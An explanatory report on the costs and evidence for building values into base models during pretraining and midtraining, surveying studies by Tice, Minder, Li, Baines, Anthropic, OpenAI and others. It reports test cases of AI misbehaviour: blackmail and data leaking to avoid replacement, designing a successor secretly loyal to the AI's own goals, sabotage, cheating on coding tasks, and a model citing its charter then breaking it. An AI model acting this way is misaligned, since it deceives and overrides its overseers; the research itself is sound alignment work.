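# Commercial incentives for and against building values into pretrained base models

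## What it means to build values into a base model, and what a developer weighs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. The company that trains it, called the developer, starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model makes predictions about an enormous body of writing, and the training process adjusts the parameters after each one to make later predictions more accurate. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a quarrel on a forum but has not been trained as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors get that training afterwards, which is mostly when developers have taught them what to refuse, when to admit doubt and whose instructions to follow.

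Building values into a base model means starting to teach them while the model is still learning to predict text. The developer changes the training text so that the model already tends toward, for example, honesty or acceptance of human oversight when assistant training begins. This costs money, and much of any benefit goes to people other than the developer. A company can therefore believe the method works and still have no business reason to use it.

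### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer gathers general text, most of it from the web, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Midtraining uses the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, with more mathematics, code, long documents or question-and-answer material. Post-training uses other methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies to users. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

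The training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, and then on roughly 4 billion tokens of conversation and 270,000 pairs of replies. The last stage has grown at the largest companies. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note that some already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

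Midtraining has no agreed boundaries. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. When the training concerns values, the format of the text helps distinguish midtraining from post-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) use "alignment midtraining" to mean training on documents that look like ordinary pretraining text, without user and assistant turns, generally before fine-tuning starts. An essay on why an AI should accept correction fits that description, while a sample chat in which an assistant accepts correction usually belongs to post-training.

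Who carries out each stage depends on how the developer sells the model. An API lets customers' software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. When customers use the model this way, the developer does all the main training, and the customer writes instructions and may pay for some extra fine-tuning on the developer's machines. The developer can also monitor the text sent in both directions.

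Under a licence for further training, the developer does the pretraining and midtraining. A downstream firm, which builds its product on the developer's model, then does some or all of the post-training, within any limits the contract sets.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train them further. Baines and colleagues ran their own midtraining and post-training on base models from Google's Gemma family and on the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to modify the "defining challenge" for the safety of open-weight models. It also matters commercially, because a downstream firm that starts from the base model doesn't get the developer's post-training but does get any values built into the base model, though further training can weaken them.

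### Where the idea came from

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual practice of letting a model learn bad behaviour from the web and then training it to unlearn that behaviour. They pretrained small models (124 million parameters) using several methods that scored each stretch of text for insults, leaked personal details or breaches of the Python style guide. These preferences were narrow, and some were closer to house style than to ethics, but feedback during pretraining matched or beat the same kind of feedback given only in fine-tuning.

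*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) goes much further but reports no experiments. It proposes rewriting the pretraining corpus as the experience of a single narrator, an "I" who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and meets simple ideas before hard ones. The sample for a novel opens with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." The values would be present throughout pretraining, starting with the first token. Existing language models would do the rewriting, which would be a huge job.

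Three of the five authors later worked with Minder and colleagues on a milder version that leaves the original text in place. By 2026 Anthropic, a large developer, was using a related method in its products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave and why, and has tested fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably.

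### What counts as a built-in value

Built-in values are dispositions that a developer deliberately gives a model during pretraining or midtraining. A disposition is a tendency to choose one way rather than another across many situations, so facts and skills don't count. Being able to recite a rule doesn't count either. Baines and colleagues produced a model that endorsed a trading charter in conversation but usually broke it for profit when dispatching ships. The definition also excludes opinions that a model picks up from the web by accident and values taught in post-training, however firmly they hold.

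Developers have four main techniques, and they can combine them.

Synthetic documents, which a language model writes for the purpose, are the simplest addition to an existing training process. Tice and colleagues generated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well, and made them about one percent of the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reprints a film outline from this set about Astra, an AI that checks another AI's code. Astra must decide between deception and truth, and "chooses a path that preserves control through transparency". Other documents explain the rules directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues train on texts that discuss a model spec, another name for a constitution, before any fine-tuning on good behaviour.

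*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of rewriting existing text. The original is a web page that shows a 1920 postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, with a flat caption and a comment box. A language model turned it into a conversation between a child and a parent, who explains, "They were called lynchings, and it's a very painful part of our history." The new version keeps the historical fact and adds a judgment on it.

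A lighter form of rewriting leaves the original text unchanged and adds annotations. Minder and colleagues insert a short first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, with references to articles of a constitution. To give an invented example, the reflection after a news report about a concealed product fault might read, "The company kept the failed tests from its customers, who had a right to know." They annotated about a tenth of their documents. Half of the annotated text was harmless, so that reflections would not appear only beside harmful material.

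Tagging labels training text without changing it. In the scheme that worked best for Korbak and colleagues, an automatic scorer rates every sentence or line, and a "good" or "bad" marker goes in front of it. In an invented forum thread, "Thanks, that fixed it" would get the good marker and "Only an idiot would ask that" the bad one. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence and to associate each with its marker. When people use the model, the developer puts the good marker at the start. Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text because discarding it reduces a model's capability and can make it less robust.

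Maini and colleagues scatter the same warning marker through unsafe passages. As the model writes, their software looks one token ahead and drops the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

Filtering removes text from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without knowledge useful for biological weapons. Their full procedure first searches each document for listed terms, then sends any document with two or more to a classifier, a small model that decides whether to keep it. A kitchen leaflet that says "Cook poultry through to kill any pathogen" contains at most one listed term, so it stays. A review of how a virus came to spread through the air would contain many, and the classifier would probably remove it.

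The filter here removes an ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance as a search result. A model with a value against helping to make weapons would decline at that point, but one that merely lacks the information has no reason to. They hypothesize that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a developer can keep a model from learning it by removing them. A propensity such as going along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise without those documents. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages was slightly easier to talk into harmful answers than one trained on everything.

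Filtering can still change how a model tends to behave if the removed text contains examples of conduct. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a training corpus, the model chose fewer harmful actions in test scenarios, although adding examples of good conduct had a much larger effect. A developer who filters text to change the model's behavior in this way is building in a value.

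Selection for quality is a harder case. Developers commonly have a language model grade sample pages for educational worth from 0 to 5, train a lightweight classifier to copy the grades, and keep the pages that score high. Such classifiers can also respond to style and length. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that favoured shorter texts. Suppose a preference for encyclopedic prose also let in more of one political outlook and shifted the finished model's opinions that way. Under the definition, the shift would not be a built-in value, because nobody chose it. It would become one if the developer noticed the shift and kept the filter because of it.

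How often this happens is unclear. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated the political leaning of several training corpora. In the broad pretraining text of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. The ratio was 1.66 to 1 in its more heavily filtered midtraining text, so quality filtering had barely changed the balance. Across eight policy issues, the stances in training text and the stances of the models had a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that the text caused the models' stances, but it makes it hard to assume that an ordinary base model has no opinions. The developer is therefore comparing values it chose with values that got there by accident, and a customer who dislikes a model's opinions will dislike them just as much if they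 were unintended.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that looks only at its own accounts should adopt built-in values when

s·B + A > G + T + L + R

Every term is a difference from the same model with ordinary post-training alone, in money, over the model's commercial life.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The benefit of the early values to everyone who uses the model. |
| s | The share of B, from 0 to 1, that the developer captures through higher prices or extra customers. |
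| A | The developer's own savings on later training and on incidents. |
| G | The cost of producing the text and training on it. |
| T | The revenue lost because the model is less capable. |
| L | The revenue lost from customers who wanted other values or none. |
| R | The cost of committing to a choice that is hard to reverse. |

B should include only the benefit that early values add beyond post-training, since the developer will pay for post-training anyway. The developer captures a share s of that benefit. The rest, (1 − s)·B, goes to customers and their users and does not count in its decision. A counts in full because the developer keeps those savings, which could come from avoiding later repairs to safety training. For example, after tests of Claude 4 turned up blackmail in fictional scenarios, Anthropic substantially reworked its safety training, as Kutasov and colleagues describe.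 If A alone exceeded G + T + L + R, the developer would adopt the method even if customers paid nothing more for it. Otherwise, s must be larger than (G + T + L + R − A) / B.

G and T are part of what researchers call the alignment tax, which is the capability, usefulness or money a developer gives up to make a model better behaved. Which of these the developer gives up depends partly on the technique. Filtering needs little new text but may discard useful material. Rewriting keeps more of the information, but a language model has to process every page that is changed.

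Aydin and colleagues anticipated the term L when they conceded that providers and clients may value a "neutral" base model that they can turn into many different products. They answer that a product has little competitive advantage if a cleverly written prompt can subvert it. This addresses only part of the objection, because a bank may well want a chatbot that resists manipulation but follows the bank's rules rather than the developer's.

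R depends mostly on timing. A developer that finds a mistake in its post-training can repeat that stage, but cleanly correcting a mistake that ran through all of pretraining means training the base model again. OpenAI chose to study midtraining because changes there are "easier to derisk" and so more likely to be adopted, and Tice and colleagues found that midtraining alone gave most of the benefit they measured. But Minder and colleagues found that some values took hold much better when they were trained in from the first token. If they are right, a developer that waits until midtraining to keep R small also gives up part of B.

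## What early values add that later training does not

A better-behaved base model adds nothing to B, the benefit in the developer's calculation, if ordinary post-training would have produced the same assistant. It is also worth little if slightly more post-training could have produced that assistant for less money.

Early values may add something because post-training examples cover only some of the situations a model will meet. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail in tests to such a gap. Nearly all of the model's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave it tools and let it act alone. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continued it the way such stories usually go in its pretraining text. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when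 the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, early values should matter most where post-training has taught the model little.

### Stories about AIs that behave well

Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed in what it contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about one percent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

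The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI must design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the goals in its developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to follow the specification. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. The team generated documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

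| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is more informative because the team generated about 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI for each matched question, so a model could score well on those questions by recalling something close to the answer. One reader of the summary that Tice and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong guessed that this closeness explained much of the effect. Recall can't explain the whole effect, since the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on unmatched questions. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger. The result is good evidence of transfer to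 similar dilemmas, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave when working for hours with a company's files.

All four models then got the same post-training, including about 176,000 safety examples. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. This 25-point gap is probably too high an estimate of B, because the safety examples mostly taught the models to turn down toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. A developer could write post-training examples about power-seeking, which Tice and colleagues did not try. They also used no reinforcement learning and trained each model only once, so the role of chance is unknown.

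### A persona that comments on what it reads

The reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted into pretraining documents are less tied to AI. They follow passages on all sorts of subjects, so the model learns to predict moral judgments about the world in general. The idea is to create one consistent character, or persona, during pretraining and then have post-training attach the assistant to it. The main experiment used models of 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, in five versions:

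- The plain version had no reflections.
- The filtered version learned nothing from documents that a classifier rated harmful, and had no reflections either.
- The first-token version had reflections throughout pretraining.
- The midtraining version had the same reflections, but only at the end.
- The double version had them throughout and then again at the end.

All five got the same 300,000 conversations in post-training, with answers in the voice of the persona. Minder and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the constitution and gave them moral dilemmas of a kind the training had never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results. It can report the fabrication, or hide it so that patients keep the drug.

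The first-token and double versions followed the constitution best, and only these two took fewer risky actions in the dilemmas. The first-token version beat the plain one by about 18 percentage points in the dilemmas. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the plain, filtered and midtraining versions ranked learning and creativity highest.

More safety conversations in post-training did not have the same effect. When Minder and colleagues raised their share from none to 60% of the total, the models became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, but their scores on the constitution and the dilemmas hardly changed. The first-token version kept its lead at every setting. This is the most direct evidence that some values are hard to add later, but it would be stronger if the extra conversations had covered a wider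 range of moral choices, instead of coming from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The models were also too small to answer the test questions reliably in their own words, so the scores are based on the probability a model assigned to each option.

The benefit also depended on the post-training. When the team post-trained on the original answers from public datasets, which don't speak in the persona's voice, the first-token version lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. A developer who pays for early values therefore has to write its later training to match. When the two match well, some content carries over even if post-training leaves it out. After the team removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, the first-token version still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate, while the plain version never cited them. Citing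 an article is a weak sign of holding a value, but these citations can only have come from pretraining.

On resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, all three versions with reflections did better than the plain and filtered ones, and the midtraining version did at least as well as the first-token one. Maini and colleagues had already cut the share of successful attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4% by combining rewriting, refusal examples and tagging in pretraining. In tests by Minder and colleagues, the same model also refused a third of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, refusals of harmless requests halved but more attacks succeeded, so at least part of the model's resistance came from its original post-training.

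### Explaining the rules before showing the behaviour

In the studies so far, the early text supplied values that later training did not address. Li and colleagues instead used early text to shape how a model interprets later examples. In their first demonstration, the examples were chats in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. Those choices could reflect a preference for affordable things, a fondness for American things, or no wider value at all. The team wrote two model specs, one explaining the choices by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural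 questions.

The second demonstration is closer to a product. An AI running a company's email learns that it may be replaced, and it could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that included Buddhist ideas about impermanence and arguments that the end does not justify the means. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on simple one-question chats that showed the intended behaviour. The table gives the rate of harmful actions.

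| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor alignment chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone did far worse than combining them with alignment chats. Adding the documents let the models reach the same performance with about 40 times fewer chats on Qwen2.5, and on Qwen3 with about 60 times fewer chats without written-out reasoning or 10 times fewer with it. This counts towards A, the developer's own savings, though the savings are smaller for a developer that already has plenty of good post-training data. On Qwen3, training on enough chats with reasoning matched the combined method, and both brought harmful actions close to zero. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that the documents' advantage might not last through very large amounts of reasoning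 training, though by then the test was too easy to show a difference.

When the spec was a list of bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety rules as a justification for harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce both demonstrations. The email result held up well. When they retrained Qwen2.5 themselves they got 6% with documents and 44% with chats only. The cheese result was much less steady. Documents about America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese chats, and that would only show that models absorb what they are trained on. The interesting claim is that the documents change what the model learns from the chats. For a value with measured strength T, this requires

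[T(documents and chats) − T(chats only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)] > 0

As an invented example, suppose the documents raise agreement with pro-American statements from 50% to 60% in a model that isn't trained on the cheese chats, and from 50% to 75% in one that is. The expression is then 25 − 10, so 15 points of the effect come from the combination. Baines and colleagues calculated this difference for two values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues had used, showed the strongest effect of all for America and none for affordability. A developer would need to test this method on a given value in a given model before relying on it.

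### What Anthropic does with Claude

Kutasov and colleagues report the only results so far for a method that is also used in a major commercial product. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on a small amount of general chat. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character kept its composure or set a boundary.

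The researchers then checked whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared several versions of a Haiku-class model, Haiku being Anthropic's smallest line, and trained each further on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Every version improved, and those that started with the constitutional documents stayed ahead. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same family of tests.

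This shows that a large developer found the method worth using. It is harder to say how much the documents contributed to the finished products, because Anthropic improved its chat data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards in the same period. The 46-point fall in blackmail doesn't measure that contribution either, since the models in that experiment had far less post-training than a product gets.

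Kutasov and colleagues also tested an alternative to their constitutional documents. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Across three tests, harmful actions fell from 22% to about 1%. Matching that result with examples much closer to the tests took around 85 million tokens. This small, well-made set of conversations, added in post-training, nearly eliminated behaviour that the constitutional documents had only reduced, but the starting points differed, so these results don't rank the two methods. They do show that B depends heavily on the quality of the post-training it is measured against. Anthropic uses both methods, and its researchers report that the gains from the two add together.

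Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash in mid-2026. The team tested the model on four situations unlike its training, including a therapy session with a client who has delusions and a five-turn conversation with an adaptive auditor. Chat examples improved all four results. Midtraining documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats. The documents were better than the chats at getting the model to state the intended traits, but early versions of the model stated them without acting on them. The team spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining before it worked. These results favor starting with the chats when a developer is free to choose either method.

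### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI ran its experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The team trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had made about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens). A second copy got the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs, and a third got neither. The team then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions that need reasoning. It left out safety training so that this would not hide the effect of the documents.

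On the two-option questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than before, and all three chose well far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The order did not hold in tests that used more realistic conversations. These included real ChatGPT exchanges selected because they tend to bring out deception, tests of compliance with OpenAI's model spec, and a version of the blackmail scenario. The blackmail scenario was the only one where the model trained on good examples clearly beat the model trained on bad examples. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on bad examples did better. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents.

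The three models were indistinguishable on average in the agentic tests, where a model might break rules in secret or cheat on an impossible coding task. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the early documents, both in these tests and in the conversations. By this measure, the documents did not reliably improve behavior in the kind of work companies buy reasoning models to do.

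### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Early text | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Stories and articles about AIs making choices | Conversations and preference pairs, with general safety examples |
| Minder and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | Reflections on all kinds of text | Conversations in the persona's voice |
| Li and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion | Discussion of a model spec | Chats that follow the spec |
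| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models, sizes unpublished | Documents about the constitution, and stories | General chat, then reinforcement learning on harmlessness |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | Documents from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning training, with no safety examples |

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Where OpenAI repeated the earlier test, it got a weaker version of the same result. Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests because their models weren't capable enough.

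The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's later training included no alignment examples. Li and colleagues found that documents have little effect on an agent until it is also trained on chats that show the behaviour they describe, and the persona experiment gave its full benefit only when the conversations matched. OpenAI's experiment is a fair test of whether early values survive without such examples, and they mostly don't seem to. But no developer would sell an assistant trained that way, so the result is a poor estimate of B for a real product.

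The type of reinforcement learning also matters. Anthropic's gain survived training that rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in an invented shipping world where an AI must assign trading crews either by a charter or by cost. They first taught a model the charter through documents, then trained it on cases in which both methods pick the same crew. The documents raised the model's later use of the charter by 34% when that training used supervised examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Versions that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

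The content of the training data may also matter. OpenAI tried only fictional scenarios and reports about AIs, while Anthropic's two studies explained principles and the reasons for them. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That seems less likely, because Li and colleagues got large effects in 32-billion-parameter models with 41 million tokens.

Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with the values in the text. In OpenAI's conversations, documents about bad AIs helped about as much as documents about good ones. Tice and colleagues saw a weaker effect of this kind. After post-training, their model with extra examples of misbehaviour was better aligned than the ordinary model, though still worse than the one with good examples. OpenAI hypothesises that any text about these failures makes them easier for the model to recognise, so it learns good behaviour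 faster later. If so, a developer could get part of B from existing writing about AI risk and would have less reason to commission stories with carefully chosen morals.

A constitutional midtraining experiment with a 120-billion-parameter model produced a result between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The model trained on 394 million tokens of synthetic documents about Claude's constitution had a blackmail rate roughly 18 percentage points lower than a model trained without them, and the gap remained after supervised fine-tuning. But its advantages in resisting user pressure and resolving conflicts between values disappeared at that stage. Baines and colleagues, in their review of the field, describe the effects as weaker when models had to resist active pressure or conflict. The experiment didn't test teaching the same material in post-training, so it can't show that midtraining was the better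 place for it.

### What post-training can do by itself

Baines and colleagues controlled exactly which rules the later examples demonstrated, so their shipping experiments separate three conditions that the other studies mix together.

When post-training showed a rule clearly, models followed it almost perfectly with or without the early documents. For two rules that appeared in the documents but never in post-training, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. Even the larger model then followed these rules only about half the time, so a customer could hardly rely on them. Some of the documents contained worked examples of the two rules, and the gains shrank when the team replaced these with general descriptions.

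The third condition was later training that contradicted the charter. A model with charter documents, trained on cases where charter and cost agreed, followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, that rate dropped to 13%. About 45,000 tokens of contrary examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. Commercial post-training includes many tasks that reward finishing the job at low cost, and a developer may not notice which of them contradict its constitution.

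Bad data had a milder effect in the email scenario. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the alignment chats oppose the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. Early values therefore gave some protection against mistakes in later data, but when a fifth of the chats opposed the spec, the rate reached 67%. That was about the same as for a model with no alignment training, though still lower than with the same chats and no documents.

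*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) also tests a way to protect a model from bad training data. A developer may need such data because it also teaches a useful skill. The team invented a new token to mark a "quarantine" setting, and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave only in that setting. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice under the quarantine label. Without the label, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same label in its instructions but had not been trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters. A cheaper method that uses only post-training suppressed the risky advice better and kept more of the useful traits. In that method, the developer tells the model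 during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, and drops this instruction afterwards.

Comparisons in the other direction are often uneven. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model trained on documents that associate AI with compassion scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from, and the answers only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole procedures, so the result doesn't show that documents are more effective per token.

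Early values can probably improve behaviour in situations the developer's later examples don't cover, and give some protection where those examples are slightly wrong. Early values don't replace good examples, and a company that can predict the situation it is worried about will usually do better to train on it directly. B should therefore be larger for general-purpose agents, which meet situations nobody planned for, than for a model that answers questions about insurance policies.

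### From the first token, or only at the end?

Tice and colleagues found little reason for a developer to start building in values before midtraining. They compared the model that had good examples throughout with one that got them only in midtraining and another that got them only in a short extra stage covering the last 1% of base-model training. Before post-training, the documents had a stronger effect the later they came. After post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for the one that got them at the very end, which had seen about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Two percentage points is a small improvement for ten times the text, and with one run per model, the difference could be chance.

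Minder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about values by comparing first-token and midtraining versions that learned from the same reflections, in equal amounts. In the moral dilemmas, the first-token version led by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Its lead on the hardest constitution questions grew from about 7 to 14 points. It had no growing lead on the full set of constitution questions, and it never led on jailbreaks.

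If that growth continued, small experiments would badly underestimate the value of early training to a company with a very large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model also had both more parameters and more training text, and each version was trained only once at each size.

The comparison may not isolate timing either. The first-token version learned each document and its reflection together. The midtraining version processed the documents a second time, but on that pass it learned only from the reflections. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues stopped the model from learning the harmful documents but kept the reflections on them, and most of the gain on the constitution disappeared. Perhaps a model needs to learn a document and its reflection at the same time. If so, a developer might get the same benefit late by using new annotated documents in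 midtraining, but nobody has published that test.

Each finding could also hold for a different kind of value. The documents in the first study describe how an AI should act in situations much like those it tests, and late exposure is enough to teach this, as it is for refusing jailbreaks. A model's answers to the dilemmas in the persona study depend on which of two good things it puts first, and this priority may form over a much longer stretch of training. If so, a developer that wants an assistant to accept correction would teach this in midtraining, while one that wants a particular moral character in unfamiliar situations would have a reason to start sooner.

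The large companies' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added their documents to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. The evidence for values from the first token comes from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and Minder and colleagues name testing larger models as their most important next step. Until someone reports those results, a developer who starts at the first token is paying for a benefit it has to extrapolate from small models.

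## What the training text costs, and what a mistake costs

To build in values from the first token, a developer must prepare text on the scale of a pretraining corpus. This can cost more than the training when the model is small, but it is a modest addition for a large model. A developer that already uses a language model to rewrite its corpus might add values at very little extra cost. R, the cost of committing to values before anyone knows how they will turn out, is harder to estimate.

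### Counting the operations

Engineers measure computation in operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. When a model reads or writes a token, each of its N parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 2N operations. Training takes about 4N more for each token to work out how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

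Suppose another model, the generator, rewrites the whole corpus once. If it has M parameters, it needs 2MD operations to read the corpus and about 2MD more to write a new version of the same length. Relative to training, the extra cost is

(2MD + 2MD) / 6ND = (2/3) × (M / N)

The length of the corpus cancels out, so only the relative size of the two models matters. With a generator of 3 billion parameters:

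| Trained model | Extra operations |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67% |
| 30 billion | 7% |
| 300 billion | 0.7% |

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use this accounting in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* to work out how much of a corpus is worth rewriting. They assume that the generator's instructions are short, and they assign the whole cost to a single trained model. For general web text, they estimated that the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at their smallest budget to 32% at one about 3,000 times larger, which fits the falling relative cost of rewriting.

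Academic experiments therefore make the method look more expensive than it would be for a large developer that uses a small model to generate the text. If the developer uses its best model instead, the figure is again 67%.

### The bill for the persona study

Minder and colleagues added short reflections instead of rewriting whole documents, which should be cheaper still. Their generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, and only these active parameters count towards M. It annotated 51.4 million documents and wrote the 2.7 billion tokens of reflections that went into the training text. For each document it saw only the part before the reflection, which comes to roughly 28 billion tokens in all. As an estimate:

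- Annotation: 2 × 3 billion × (28 billion + 2.7 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations
- Training: 6 × 3 billion × 500 billion = 9 × 10²¹ operations

Annotation would then add about 2%.

This estimate leaves out the constitution, the guidelines for applying it and the directions for writing the reflection, all of which the generator received with every document. By a rough count, these instructions total about 6,000 tokens, while the average passage it commented on was about 550. Processing the instructions afresh 51.4 million times would add about 310 billion tokens and raise the estimate elevenfold, to 23%. Caching avoids most of this increase because the computer processes the shared instructions once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them for each document.

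The measured cost was far higher than either estimate. Annotating the text with reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that run these models), roughly twice the 6,300 it took to train the 3-billion-parameter model on them.

Part of the explanation is that an operation takes longer when a model is writing. During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can use the parameters many times each time it fetches them from memory. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip must fetch the parameters again at every step. Writing many documents at once lets them share each fetch, but the chip still spends much of its time waiting for memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that chips do 3 to 5 times less useful work when writing short texts than when reading.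 The persona team's generator reached 5–15% of the hardware's theoretical speed, compared with 39–42% in training.

That accounts for a factor of about three to eight, but the measured bill was about a hundred times the 2% estimate. Rereading the instructions could explain much of the rest if caching worked poorly. The generator also wrote an analysis and a third-person version of every reflection, but the main models were not trained on either.

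Even so, annotation would add a smaller percentage to the training compute of a larger model, because the compute needed for annotation depends on the corpus and not on the model. At the same efficiency, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 63,000 GPU-hours to train on the same text, and annotation would add about 21%. For a 300-billion-parameter model, it would add about 2%.

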